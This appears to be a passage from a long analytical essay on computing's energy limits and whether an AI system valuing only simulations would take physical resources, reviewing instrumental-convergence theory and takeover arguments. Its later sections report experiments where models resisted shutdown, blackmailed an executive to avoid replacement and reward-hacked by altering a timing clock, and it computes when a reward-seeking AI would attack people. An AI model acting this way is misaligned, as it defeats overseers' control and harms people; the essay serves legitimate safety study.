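| 10¹⁷ | 63 kW | 3.2 billion | 1.4 W | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10²¹ | 625 MW | 320,000 | 14 kW | 14 billion |

Current machines could run about 40 minds for every person alive if each mind needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, but fewer than one for every two people if each needs 10¹⁷. With today's technology, 1% of the sunlight could support a population smaller than ours or thousands of times larger, depending on how much computation a mind needs, which we don't know because we don't understand the brain well enough. Near the Landauer limit, the number of minds exceeds the present human population in every row.

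The last row is doubtful, though. A real brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough for at most 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. The program in the last row would need about 750 times as many, making it much more wasteful than the brain it imitates. Carlsmith based one of his upper bounds on a similar argument about the brain's energy supply.

The estimates also depend on assumptions about hardware. Using 8-bit arithmetic, which NVIDIA's machines do more than four times as fast, would cut the power for a 10¹⁵ mind to about 140 watts. A machine at the limit that Ho and colleagues estimated for conventional chips would use 3.4 watts. If a circuit needed only 50 erasures per operation instead of 5,000, the Landauer figures would improve a hundredfold. A reversible computer could use even less energy.

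### How detailed does a simulated world have to be?

A mind also needs surroundings, and the energy needed to simulate them depends almost entirely on the level of detail. Showing the occupant of a simulated room 10 million points of colour 60 times a second, at 10,000 operations per point, takes 6 × 10¹² operations per second. A current system could do this on about 4 watts, less than any mind in the table needs.

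Simulating the air molecule by molecule would take far more computation. The room contains about 1.2 × 10²⁷ molecules, and a simulation that tracks each one must advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), or 10¹⁵ steps for every second in the room. Even at one operation per molecule per step, which is far too few, the total is 1.2 × 10⁴² operations per second. The near-Landauer machine would need between 4% and 5% of the Sun's output to simulate the air alone.

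The version that uses fewer resources works because a program can add detail when somebody looks for it. If the occupant opens a drawer, the program generates the contents and stores them. If she looks at a leaf through a microscope, it has to supply plausible cells, but only for that leaf and only while she is looking. A simulation run as an end in itself needs only the detail its inhabitants would notice or care about.

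Simulation used as a means allows fewer shortcuts, because the results have to be true. Someone testing a drug needs to model how its atoms fit against a protein, but not the air in the laboratory. In the comments on *Dreams of AIXI*, Cannell pointed out that nobody has to simulate a computer's molecules to run its software, and argued that brains allow a similar shortcut. He also conceded that predicting a physical system's behavior with perfect accuracy would take a computer with at least as much mass as the system.

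Simulating human history takes surprisingly little computation if the detail is limited to what people perceive. In his paper on the simulation argument, Bostrom estimated that the mental activity of everyone who has ever lived amounts to 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. Current machines running on 200 terawatts would need between five weeks and a century to perform that many. They would never finish simulating every atom of the Earth.

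### Signal delay and the size of a mind

Cannell used physics to argue that powerful AI systems would stay small. He wrote that a computer can store more with more mass and compute more with more energy, but becomes less efficient as it gets bigger because signals take longer to cross it. He concluded that even the most intelligent machines were very unlikely to reach the size of a planet. Based on this argument, he guessed that machine intelligence might take little of the Earth's mass but much of its sunlight.

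Delay does limit a fast mind, as it does Hanson's ems. At the H100's clock speed, light travels only 16 centimetres per cycle. Suppose signals take about 10 milliseconds to cross a human brain, and a machine that thinks s times as fast needs its signals to cross it s times as quickly. Its greatest width is then

L = c × 0.01 s⁻¹,

with c, the speed of light, in metres per second. A mind at human speed could be 3,000 kilometres wide. At 1,000 times human speed the limit is 3 kilometres, and at a million times it is 3 metres.

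Two things weaken the conclusion that a fast mind must be small. First, much of the work in brains and computers is local, so a large system could have fast parts that exchange information slowly. Second, a small, fast mind would be hard to cool. A mind that needs 10¹⁵ operations per second at human speed needs 10²¹ at a million times that speed, which on current hardware would take 625 megawatts in a space 3 metres wide. The mind would have to be far more efficient, larger, or slower.

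Communication delay limits how large a single mind can be, but it doesn't limit how many minds an AI system can run. Separate computers can work on their own, so the system could build a billion of them, and the total matter and energy they use would grow with their number. Distance hardly matters for jobs that can wait. One reader of Centauri Dreams noted that a computer on the far side of the Sun would take about 35 minutes to return an answer, which might be acceptable for training an AI.

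Cannell's estimate of mass holds up better. The 200-terawatt example needs about 80 billion of NVIDIA's chips. If each weighs 25 kilograms with its share of the rack and cooling, they would weigh 2 billion tonnes in total. The solar panels would cover roughly 5 million square kilometres, about half the area of the United States, and would weigh 50 billion tonnes at 10 kilograms per square metre. Together, the chips and panels would weigh about half as much as the material the world now uses in a year, although the ore would weigh more than the finished equipment. Their mass would be only about a hundred-billionth of the Earth's.

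In this example, the panels weigh 25 times as much as the computers. The 200 terawatts would also exceed the roughly 100 terawatts that the world's plants store through photosynthesis. The power supply is therefore a better first guide than the computers to how much such a system would leave for people.

### If computing kept growing

In a working paper described by Centauri Dreams, the astronomers Greg Laughlin and Fred Adams and two colleagues estimated how soon computing could need that much power. They calculated that artificial computing used power equal to about two ten-millionths of the sunlight reaching Earth. They also counted the copying of DNA as computation, and found that the biosphere did about a million times as much computing as all our machines, about ten times as efficiently. If computing kept growing, its power needs would overtake the biosphere's in roughly a century,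 and at about that time they would reach the 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that Earth's whole surface receives.

Data centres used about 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If that rate continued, their demand would reach 10¹⁷ watts in about 92 years. At 8% a year, it would take 187 years. These growth rates already include gains in efficiency, so demand could grow faster if conventional chips reached their efficiency limit and nothing replaced them.

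Hardly anything grows at 17% a year for a century, so this calculation shouldn't be read as a forecast. A reader of the article imagined a 19th-century economist urging the government to train more blacksmiths because the trend in transport called for so many horseshoes. Laughlin and his colleagues treated the calculation as a reason growth might stop. They argued that a superhuman AI would have to arrive, and change civilisation, before energy ran short. They thought computing could become more than ten million times as efficient. But at 17% a year, a ten-millionfold improvement would delay the shortage by only about a century if growth in the number of computations doesn't slow.

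### Planets and stars as computers

Some designs avoid the Earth's limits by putting computers in space. In a 1999 paper on "Jupiter brains", Anders Sandberg examined how energy, heat and signal delay would constrain computers the size of planets. Robert Bradbury proposed "Matrioshka brains", named after Russian nesting dolls, in which shells of computers surround a star. The innermost shell runs on starlight, and each shell further out runs on the waste heat of the one inside it.

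Cannell found such schemes about as realistic as filling the universe with Charles Babbage's mechanical calculators. A commenter on his post disagreed. In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, machines dismantle the planet Mercury to make tiny computers. The commenter suggested imagining a quadrillion ordinary processors in orbit instead, since we already know how to mine, make chips and travel in space. At 100 grams each, those processors would use less than a billionth of Mercury's mass. Energy would still be the larger demand, because at 60 watts each they would draw 6 × 10¹⁶ watts, more than half the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface.

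The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A machine that used all of this power near the Landauer limit could run about 2.6 × 10²⁸ minds, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. A message would take 17 minutes to cross a shell as wide as the Earth's orbit, so the machine could host either a vast population of minds or a single, very slow one. Bradbury's design is therefore compatible with Cannell's physics. It would suit a system aiming for as much computation as possible, while Cannell's small machines would suit one aiming for the fastest possible thought.

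A system that wanted the most computation might also wait. Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Ćirković proposed in 2017 that advanced civilisations may be dormant, saving their resources until the universe cools. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit, known as the Landauer limit, is proportional to temperature, and the radiation that fills space will eventually cool from about 3 kelvin to around 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The same store of energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits.

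In a 2019 reply, Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel objected that the proposal assumes a computer can get rid of entropy only by sending heat into the background radiation. Today's universe contains many other systems far from their maximum entropy, and a computer can transfer its unwanted information to those instead, one bit for one bit. That rate doesn't depend on the temperature of the background, so a civilisation doesn't gain this advantage by waiting for it to cool.

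The reply removes the main reason for dormancy, but both sides treat the supply of usable resources as the limit on computation. Stars use up that supply as they shine, whether or not anyone is computing. A system that wanted to run as many simulations as possible would have a reason to secure matter and energy early, even if it intended to run most of the simulations later.

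## Would an AI that values only simulated outcomes leave physical resources alone?

Suppose an AI system cares only about what happens inside its simulations. It would have no preference about whether the forest beside its data centre is standing or felled, so the forest's fate would depend on whether clearing the land would help the system to simulate more.

### Using things without caring about them

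An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Omohundro expected a system with almost any goal to seek resources for this reason. His chess machine, for example, would seek more computers so that it could play more games. If the goal is a simulated town, more computers could give the town more residents or keep it running longer. By the same reasoning, the system would resist being switched off, because the town would have no residents if its server stopped running.

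Greater efficiency doesn't remove this incentive. If better chips double the simulation a unit of energy supports, another unit of energy becomes twice as valuable to a system trying to run as much simulation as possible.

The website for *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same point with human examples. Humans evolved on the surface and have few feelings about what lies a hundred metres below it, yet they dig enormous pit mines because they want things made of metal. They don't eat silage, which is fermented grass, but they make a lot of it to feed cattle. An AI system could likewise want copper as a step towards a simulation.

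These examples show that people can use things they don't care about, but they are weaker evidence of how much a system would take. People leave nearly all the rock beneath them in place because digging it up would cost more than it's worth.

### The Benson-Tilsen and Soares model

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions, each in some state, such as "forest standing" or "forest cleared". At every time step, an agent chooses an action for each region. The action and the region's current state together determine the region's next state.

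The agent also has a pool of resources, which can include matter, energy and technology. It divides the pool among the regions, and each region's share determines which actions the agent can take there. An action may use up resources, return them, or produce new ones for the next step. Regions affect one another only through this shared pool.

The agent's utility is

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

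where sᵢ is the final state of region i. If Uᵢ is the same for every state of a region, the agent is indifferent to that region. It chooses whichever feasible sequence of actions and allocations gives the highest total at the end.

A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that returns all the resources it borrows and at some point produces extra. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results about such opportunities:

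1. If the agent is indifferent to a region and a cheap lunch there doesn't interfere with an optimal plan, at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region.
2. If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes resources from the region.
3. If the agent does care about the region, every optimal plan still takes resources from it when the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could matter to the agent.

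"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates this with a "Bit Universe", in which every region is a row of bits. The agent can permanently ruin a bit to get one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. The agent's utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

Suppose the simulation starts as 0000, the forest starts as 1011, and the agent values only 1s in the simulation. Without the forest, the agent has to burn two simulation bits to set the other two to 1. If it burns the four forest bits instead, it can set all four simulation bits to 1.

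If the agent values a 1 in the forest twice as much as a 1 in the simulation, it stops burning the forest and burns one of the simulation's bits to turn the forest's only 0 into a 1. The forest becomes 1111, even if its inhabitants liked the 0. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such an agent leaves no region alone, whether or not it cares about the region.

The theorems in "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" are easy to prove, as the paper acknowledges, so the conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions. The theorems assume that the agent knows what every action will do and always finds the best plan. The second theorem shows only that the agent takes some resources, not how much. The Bit Universe agent strips the forest because every bit it burns yields a net gain of energy, whereas a real forest might have a few acres worth clearing and many that aren't.

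Counting only the final state is also an awkward way to value a simulated life, which matters while it is going on. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes the model with utility added up over every time step. That suits simulated lives better, and it counts delay as a loss. If the agent has to pause its town for a month to clear the forest, it loses a month of simulated life.

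### A simulated town and a forest

Suppose an AI system has 100 units of energy, and each unit runs its simulated town for one day. The system values each simulated day at one point and places no value on a forest it could clear for solar panels. Clearing the forest and installing the panels takes 10 units and produces 40, so the system could run the town for 130 days instead of 100. If the panels produced 10 units or less, the system would gain nothing by clearing the forest.

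| Situation | Points if it leaves the forest | Points if it clears the forest | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 130 | Clear |
| Clearing takes 50 units | 100 | 90 | Leave |
| The panels produce only 8 units | 100 | 98 | Leave |
| The system wants only 100 days | 100 | 100 | Either |
| It values the standing forest at 20 points | 120 | 130 | Clear |
| It values the standing forest at 40 points | 140 | 130 | Leave |
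| Clearing brings a 30% chance of shutdown before the town runs | 100 | 91 | Leave |
| It can also get a net 100 units from a desert | 200 | 230 | Clear |
| It has equipment for the desert or the forest, but not both | 200 | 130 | Leave |

More generally, clearing is better if

(1 − p) × V(R + y − c) > V(R) + w,

where R is the energy the system already has, y is what the forest would yield, c is the cost of clearing it, p is the chance that clearing leads to shutdown, and w is the value the system puts on the standing forest. V gives the value of the simulation that a given amount of energy can run.

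The two desert rows show why a richer source elsewhere doesn't necessarily protect the forest. Benson-Tilsen and Soares stress that a system can use both. The desert protects the forest only if exploiting the desert ties up equipment or attention needed to exploit the forest.

The system could also buy the timber. Some critics of Omohundro argue that trade and cooperation are also useful for almost any goal, so intelligent systems should tend to behave well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that their agent would trade, but only while trade gets it more than taking would. In the formula, laws and guards protect the forest by raising c and p. They offer much less protection against a system that people can't resist.

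Wealth can make a system more cautious. A system with 100 units of resources would accept up to a 23% chance of shutdown to gain another 30. With a million units, it would accept only about a 0.003% chance for the same gain, because it would have far more to lose. But a system that rich may also be too powerful for anyone to shut down.

### Goals that need only so much

In the starting case, every extra day of simulation adds the same value. Suppose instead that returns diminish, with V equal to the natural logarithm of energy. A system with 100 units of energy then gains 0.26 points by taking the forest's 30 units, while a system with a million gains 0.00003. The gain never reaches zero, so diminishing returns alone don't protect the forest. But a very slight concern would be enough to make a system with a million units spare it.

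A bounded goal, which a system can achieve completely, can give the system less reason to acquire resources. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow gives the example of an AI system that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology or hoarding resources would only delay the delivery.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin uses such cases to build a wider objection to Nick Bostrom's argument that a superintelligent system with almost any goals would have reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources, because doing so would promote those goals. Sharadin asks what it means to "promote" a goal. One natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this doesn't specify what the action is being compared with. He argues that the comparison has to be with some particular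 alternative.

Acquiring extreme resources rather than none helps with almost any goal. But this is worrying only if a system must choose between those two, and people could prevent that by giving every AI system a basic income. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources would be dangerous, but many goals don't provide one. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

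This is a good reply to the claim that almost every goal calls for extreme resources. It is less reassuring about a system that wants as many simulated lives as possible, because extreme resources serve that goal better than moderate ones. The goal is also a matter of degree, so it doesn't fit well with a definition based on the probability of success. Sharadin considers another account, in which an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely, and argues that this doesn't support Bostrom's general claim either. But if the goal is as many simulated lives as possible, a world with two million seems to match it better than a world with one million.

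Uncertainty can also lead a system with a bounded goal to take more resources than the goal seems to require. Suppose a system maximises its chance of running a town for exactly 100 days, and that chance is already 99%. If the forest's energy would provide a backup and raise the chance to 99.9%, the system would still clear the forest, unless clearing it carried more than about a 0.9% risk of shutdown.

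A satisficing system, which accepts any plan that is good enough, could stop at 99%. Herbert Simon proposed such designs in 1956. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that satisficing isn't obviously safe, because one way to get a good enough result is to build a powerful helper that maximises. A designer would have to rule out such plans as well as set a modest target.

An AI system with a short horizon has less reason to take physical resources, because physical projects need time to return more than they use. If clearing a forest for solar panels takes 10 units of energy and the panels return 4 a year, the project takes two and a half years to break even, so a system that cares only about the next year would leave the trees alone. A system running a fast simulation could have a short horizon in physical time even if its goal sounds distant, since a town simulated at 1,000 times normal speed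 can live through 1,000 years in one physical year. However, a company that keeps starting new simulated towns has a longer horizon than any of its systems and may build the panels itself.

### Would a wireheading system be harmless?

A wireheading system, such as a chess machine that increases its own win counter, might seem to need even fewer physical resources than a system with a simulated town, because it can set its score without using the forest.

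If the machine's goal is to make the number in its counter as large as possible, it may need more memory. Each extra bit roughly doubles the largest number an ordinary binary counter can hold, so a machine that could extend its counter would always gain by adding more bits. A fixed maximum removes this incentive because the machine can fill the counter almost immediately, but the machine still has to keep it full.

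*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all systems will guard against corruption of the part of themselves that measures success. A system that wants only its signal would protect that signal for the same reason, even though its designers would regard the signal as already corrupt.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, argue that this protection could be catastrophic for people. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to an AI system as its reward. The system can't tell from past rewards whether it is being rewarded for the number on the box or the number the camera sees, because the two have always been the same. It can find out by holding up paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward goes up,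 it has learned that the number the camera sees determines its reward.

The system would then try to keep the paper showing a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. People might take the paper away, and equipment might fail, so the system could always make its reward a little safer by using more energy, including energy that people need to grow food.

Their argument depends on several assumptions:

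- The system is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of running experiments.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the interpretation its designers intended.
- Testing the two interpretations costs little.
- A system with a rich enough range of actions can probably achieve anything that theory doesn't rule out.
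- A sufficiently advanced system would beat weaker opponents in a contest it is possible to win.

The assumption about bias can be challenged. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reward changes a system during training by strengthening the computations that led to it, and that this needn't make the system want reward itself. A system trained with the box might care about the world, or about something nobody anticipated. It might still take resources, but it would have no reason to guard the camera.

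Even a system that does want reward may gain little from making it safer. Suppose its reward is already at the maximum of 1 per year, and each year brings a chance p of losing it forever. If the system values each year at γ times the year before, its expected total is

1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

The table shows what it would gain by cutting p from 1% to 0.1%.

| Value of each year relative to the one before (γ) | Expected total at 1% risk | Expected total at 0.1% risk | Gain |
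|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 1,000 | 900% |
| 90% | 9.17 | 9.91 | 8% |
| 50% | 1.98 | 2.00 | 0.9% |

Suppose the only way to reduce the risk is to attack the people who might interfere, and the attack has a 20% chance of getting the system shut down immediately. A system that values all years equally would attack, since 80% of 1,000 is much more than 100. With a γ of 90%, it would not attack, since 80% of 9.91 is less than 9.17. A wireheading system could therefore be dangerous if it is patient, though an impatient one might keep its counter full and do nothing else.

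Cohen and colleagues also discuss designs that could avoid the problem, including systems that plan only a short way ahead or that imitate people instead of planning for reward. So their conclusion is about agents that plan far ahead and learn what to want from their reward.

### What the theorems leave unproved

Thorstad finds it plausible that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly, much as he grinds up coffee beans every morning. But he says this point is not new, and argues that it falls far short of showing that advanced AI in general would seize power.

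Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that they permanently disempowered humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and he finds that the theorems don't establish it.

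Thorstad also describes a "wise fool" problem. The agent in these models is clever enough to defeat humanity but makes decisions in a very simple way. An agent that sophisticated could presumably represent moral limits or care about several things at once. AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgments, so he thinks anyone who expects a superintelligent system to ignore such judgments has to argue for that claim.

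Thorstad also points out that the designers of an agent in the Bit Universe have to choose how much weight each region gets, and the model gives no reason to expect a low weight for the region where people live. With a high enough weight, the agent would move resources into that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have a partial answer. The 1111 forest also came from a high weight, and a large weight on the wrong description of what people want could do a lot of damage. Thorstad replies that their claims about how complicated human preferences are, and how little an AI system's preferences would resemble them, go beyond what the theorems prove.

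Some of his suggested fixes would work in the forest example. For instance, the system could multiply an action's value by the probability that people would judge it morally acceptable. If that probability were 60% for clearing the forest and 100% for leaving it, clearing would score 78 and leaving would score 100. The system would have to estimate the probability honestly and keep following the rule even when a large gain was at stake. Whether designers can ensure this depends on how hard it is to align AI systems with human values, an open question that neither the theorems nor Thorstad's criticisms answer.

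Most of this criticism is less damaging to the narrower claim about a system that cares only about simulations, because such a system by definition puts no weight on the forest or the people in it. Thorstad's case gives us reason to doubt that anyone would build such a system, or that designers would leave out every safeguard, but it doesn't give the system a reason to leave the forest alone.

### Randomly chosen desires

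Bostrom's argument is supposed to work even if we know nothing about what an AI system wants. Gallow tested this by treating a system's desires as a random draw from all possible desires. Under this approach, no outcome is more desirable on average than any other, and knowing how much the system wants one outcome doesn't help predict how much it wants another.

Under these conditions, a random system is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, because for every set of desires that favours clearing the forest, an equally likely set favours keeping it. Gallow did find three weak biases, towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve the system's desires, and acts that allow more choices later. He found no general bias towards the system acquiring resources, improving its own abilities or staying alive.

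He uses Russian roulette to distinguish the bias towards more choices from a survival instinct. A system can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round that has a one in six chance of killing it. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, a random system may well prefer to play.

One reader of the draft objected that comparing two complete plans doesn't show which first step a system is likely to take. Suppose one door leads to a single prize and another leads to a choice of nine. A system with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of any two prizes. But its favourite of the ten is behind the second door 90% of the time, so it will usually open that one. Similarly, most of the best plans might begin with acquiring better technology, even though the system is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans.

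Gallow replied that two biases would work against each other in the reader's more complicated example. More plans begin with acquiring technology, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect would be stronger. The reader seems right that the first step is what matters for predicting behaviour. Whether resources are like the second door depends on the situation, because acquiring them can also use up time and close off other options.

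Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works out when this kind of prediction succeeds. He defines an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything a second position does, and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position expands the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept some risk to reach it. More money, energy or computing might expand an agent's abilities in this way, though Tarsney says we have to idealise quite a bit to treat them as useful for any goal at all.

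In real choices, one option rarely offers more of everything than another, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 25% and leaves each of the rest at about 8%. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other nine equally would choose the first position, but an agent that likes only one outcome would choose the second, because it gives that outcome a 25% chance instead of about 11%.

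The prediction becomes much stronger if an agent could get close to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome it wants with near certainty. Such power would help with almost any goal, so Tarsney thinks most agents would be tempted to seek it unless doing so required large sacrifices or they already expected to do very well without it. He expects the theory to predict much less in a world with many powerful competitors.

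Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he leaves open how often one agent's power comes at another's expense. He gives the example of a group ordering pizza in which everyone would happily go along with anyone else's suggestion, so each person has absolute power over the toppings. An AI system and its neighbours could share power in this way over events inside a simulation, which the neighbours may not care about, but they couldn't both use the same unit of electricity.

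Gallow's random systems include some that love forests and others that hate them. The system with the simulated town does neither, so only the forest's effect on the town affects its choice. We therefore don't need to assume random desires for this system, and its behaviour is easier to predict. If it wants as much simulation as possible, it would take resources whenever it expected to gain more simulation than it lost by taking them.

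### Tests of current models

Researchers have looked for instrumental goals in language models, mostly by testing whether the models avoid being shut down. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave models a series of simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, each model received a message that requesting the next problem would shut down the computer. The model could prevent this by changing the shutdown program.

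In an early version of the experiment, OpenAI's o3 interfered with its shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow it. In later versions, the rate reached 97% for some models and prompts. The rate depended on how clearly the instructions were worded and whether they suggested self-preservation.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, suspected that the models were just trying to finish their work. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over completing the problems, the models they tested stopped interfering entirely. Schlatter and colleagues found that some other models still interfered under clearer instructions, so ambiguity may not explain every case. Avoiding shutdown to finish a task would still be an instrumental goal, though a clear instruction can apparently override it in some models.

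In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models in a fictional company. In one scenario, a model that managed the company's e-mail learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other ways of avoiding replacement. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55% of runs where it said it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it said it was being tested.

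*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) comes closer to testing resource acquisition. The researchers put agents into a simulated grid world where they needed energy to survive and could gather it, share it, reproduce or attack one another. When energy was extremely scarce, attack rates in the strongest models rose above 80%. In another version, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from across a deadly area, and the share that complied fell from 100% to 33%. The agents may have been following patterns from stories and games about survival. The energy and treasure were also simulated, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would take physical resources for the sake of a simulation.

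Some models also try to raise their score instead of doing the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reported that o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of AI research tasks and 0.7% of runs on a broader set of software tasks. In one case, o3 was asked to speed up a program but changed the clock that measured the speed. METR thought cheating was more common in the research tasks because the model could see exactly how the scoring worked. Such cheating resembles the first step in Cohen and colleagues' argument, where a system learns to control its own reward. None of these runs tested the later step, where the system takes energy or equipment to protect that control.

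The results can depend heavily on a sentence or two of instructions. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added a short text to each prompt that either encouraged or discouraged behaviour such as self-copying and avoiding shutdown. In one version of the open model Qwen3, the rate of such behaviour was about 82% with the encouraging text and 3% with the discouraging one. It is therefore hard to say how strong a model's tendency is without specifying the prompt.

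These experiments show that current models sometimes take instrumental steps that nobody asked for, but they provide very little evidence about what a much stronger system would do with physical resources such as forests. None of the models had a stable goal confined to a simulation, and none could build a power station. A stronger system would be better at noticing when physical resources would help it and at getting them without being stopped. It might also be better at understanding and following an instruction to leave them alone.

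## Would AI systems spare the parts of Earth that people need?

An AI system seeking more matter and energy might get them from places where nobody lives. Zeljko Svedic expected an advanced AI to head for the Arctic and then the stars. He argued that machines don't need air, water or mild temperatures, so deserts, asteroids and empty space would suit them better than farmland, and that fighting people would use up resources. He also warned that trying to control an AI system could give it a reason to fight that it would otherwise lack.

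### Where machines can work

Svedic is right about the machines themselves, since chips don't need oxygen, and damp or salty air only shortens their life. But the industry that makes and runs chips depends more on the parts of Earth that people need. Data centres use air and often water for cooling, chip factories need large amounts of very pure water, and most ports and power lines are near people because people built them for their own use.

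Users with different needs can still compete for the same resource. A salmon and a dam builder may want the same river for different reasons. Crops and solar panels both need sunlight, and flat, sunny land suits both.

Deserts could meet a large demand. In the earlier example of a system running on 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth's surface, the panels would cover a little over half of the Sahara. If the system then doubled in size, it would need more land than the whole Sahara.

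Space has far more room and no nights or clouds, but it has no air to carry heat away. A 100-megawatt data centre in orbit would need at least 110,000 square metres of radiators at room temperature, even if they gave off heat from both sides. The asteroid belt has about a 2,500th of Earth's mass, but that is still about a billion times the mass of the computers in the 1% example. Sunlight there is about a seventh as strong as near Earth, so solar panels would have to be larger.

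A system that needed a fixed amount of computing might therefore settle in a desert or among the asteroids, but one that always sought more could use those places and farmland too. It would also have a reason to use nearby resources before leaving for other stars. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun is eight light-minutes away and holds most of the mass within four light-years of Earth.

### One part in two billion

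Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues that having plenty elsewhere doesn't make a system give up what is close by. He considers a system that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and must decide whether to leave a gap for Earth. Earth blocks a disc of area πR² out of a sphere of area 4πd², where R is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun. Its share of the Sun's output is

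R²/(4d²) = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Giving Earth its sunlight for a year would cost the system as much energy as the whole Sun gives off in 14 milliseconds.

Yudkowsky compares asking AI systems to spare what people need with asking Bernard Arnault, whose wealth he puts at $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he doesn't send $77 to everyone who might like it. In Yudkowsky's view, whether Arnault gives the money depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

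People who expect AI to spare Earth use the same figure, because it suggests that even very slight concern for people would be enough. Both readings fit the rule for clearing a forest in the previous section. A system that places no value on Earth has a reason to take Earth's sunlight if it gains anything by doing so, but one that places even a billionth of its total value on Earth does better to leave the light alone. A one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything in the attempt would also be enough to deter it.

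In practice, leaving the gap might mean giving up more sunlight. The Sun is much wider than Earth, so a shell of collectors at Mercury's distance would need a hole about 860,000 kilometres across for the whole Sun to be visible from Earth. That hole would take up about 0.0014% of the shell, roughly 30,000 times Earth's share of sunlight. The equivalent request to Arnault would rise from $77 to $2.3 million. The system could recover most of the difference by placing more collectors further out to catch the light that missed Earth.

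Keeping people alive takes much less energy than Earth receives. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about one 200,000th of the sunlight that falls on the planet. A system with the goal of keeping people alive wouldn't need the resources of a large solar system to do so.

Some AI systems might be content with a few gigawatts, but Yudkowsky expects companies to keep training AI to work harder, because persistent systems are more profitable. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would call it a failure and build another. As an example of persistence, he cites OpenAI's o1, which was taking a computer security test when the program it was supposed to attack failed to start. The model found another flaw in the test setup, started the program itself and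 made it output the answer.

The o1 example is good evidence that training can make a system persist at a set task. It is weaker evidence that a system would keep acquiring energy after finishing the task, since o1's trick was a way to finish sooner. But the argument about replacement doesn't depend on o1. If developers keep building new systems, a single one that keeps acquiring energy without limit is enough to use the sunlight that all the others left.

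### Starting on Earth

Earth's sunlight is a tiny share of the energy available to an AI system only if that system already captures most of the Sun's output. The first advanced AI systems will have the mines, grids and factories that people built, which are on Earth.

| Power the system gets from space | Earth's sunlight as a share of all it could use |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| As much as Earth receives | 50% |
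| 1,000 times as much | 0.1% |
| A million times as much | 0.0001% |
| All the rest of the Sun's output | 0.000000045% |

Leaving Earth needn't take much energy. A square metre of solar panel weighing 10 kilograms needs at least 625 megajoules to escape Earth's gravity, which it could generate in about four weeks of constant sunlight. Rockets use many times this minimum, because most of their launch weight is fuel.

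Equipment is a bigger obstacle. Generating 200 terawatts in space with such panels would mean launching about 7 billion tonnes. At 100 tonnes a flight and 1,000 flights a day, that would take about 200 years. Thinner panels and lunar factories would help, but the system would have to build the first of those factories with equipment from Earth. A system trying to grow quickly would probably expand on Earth first.

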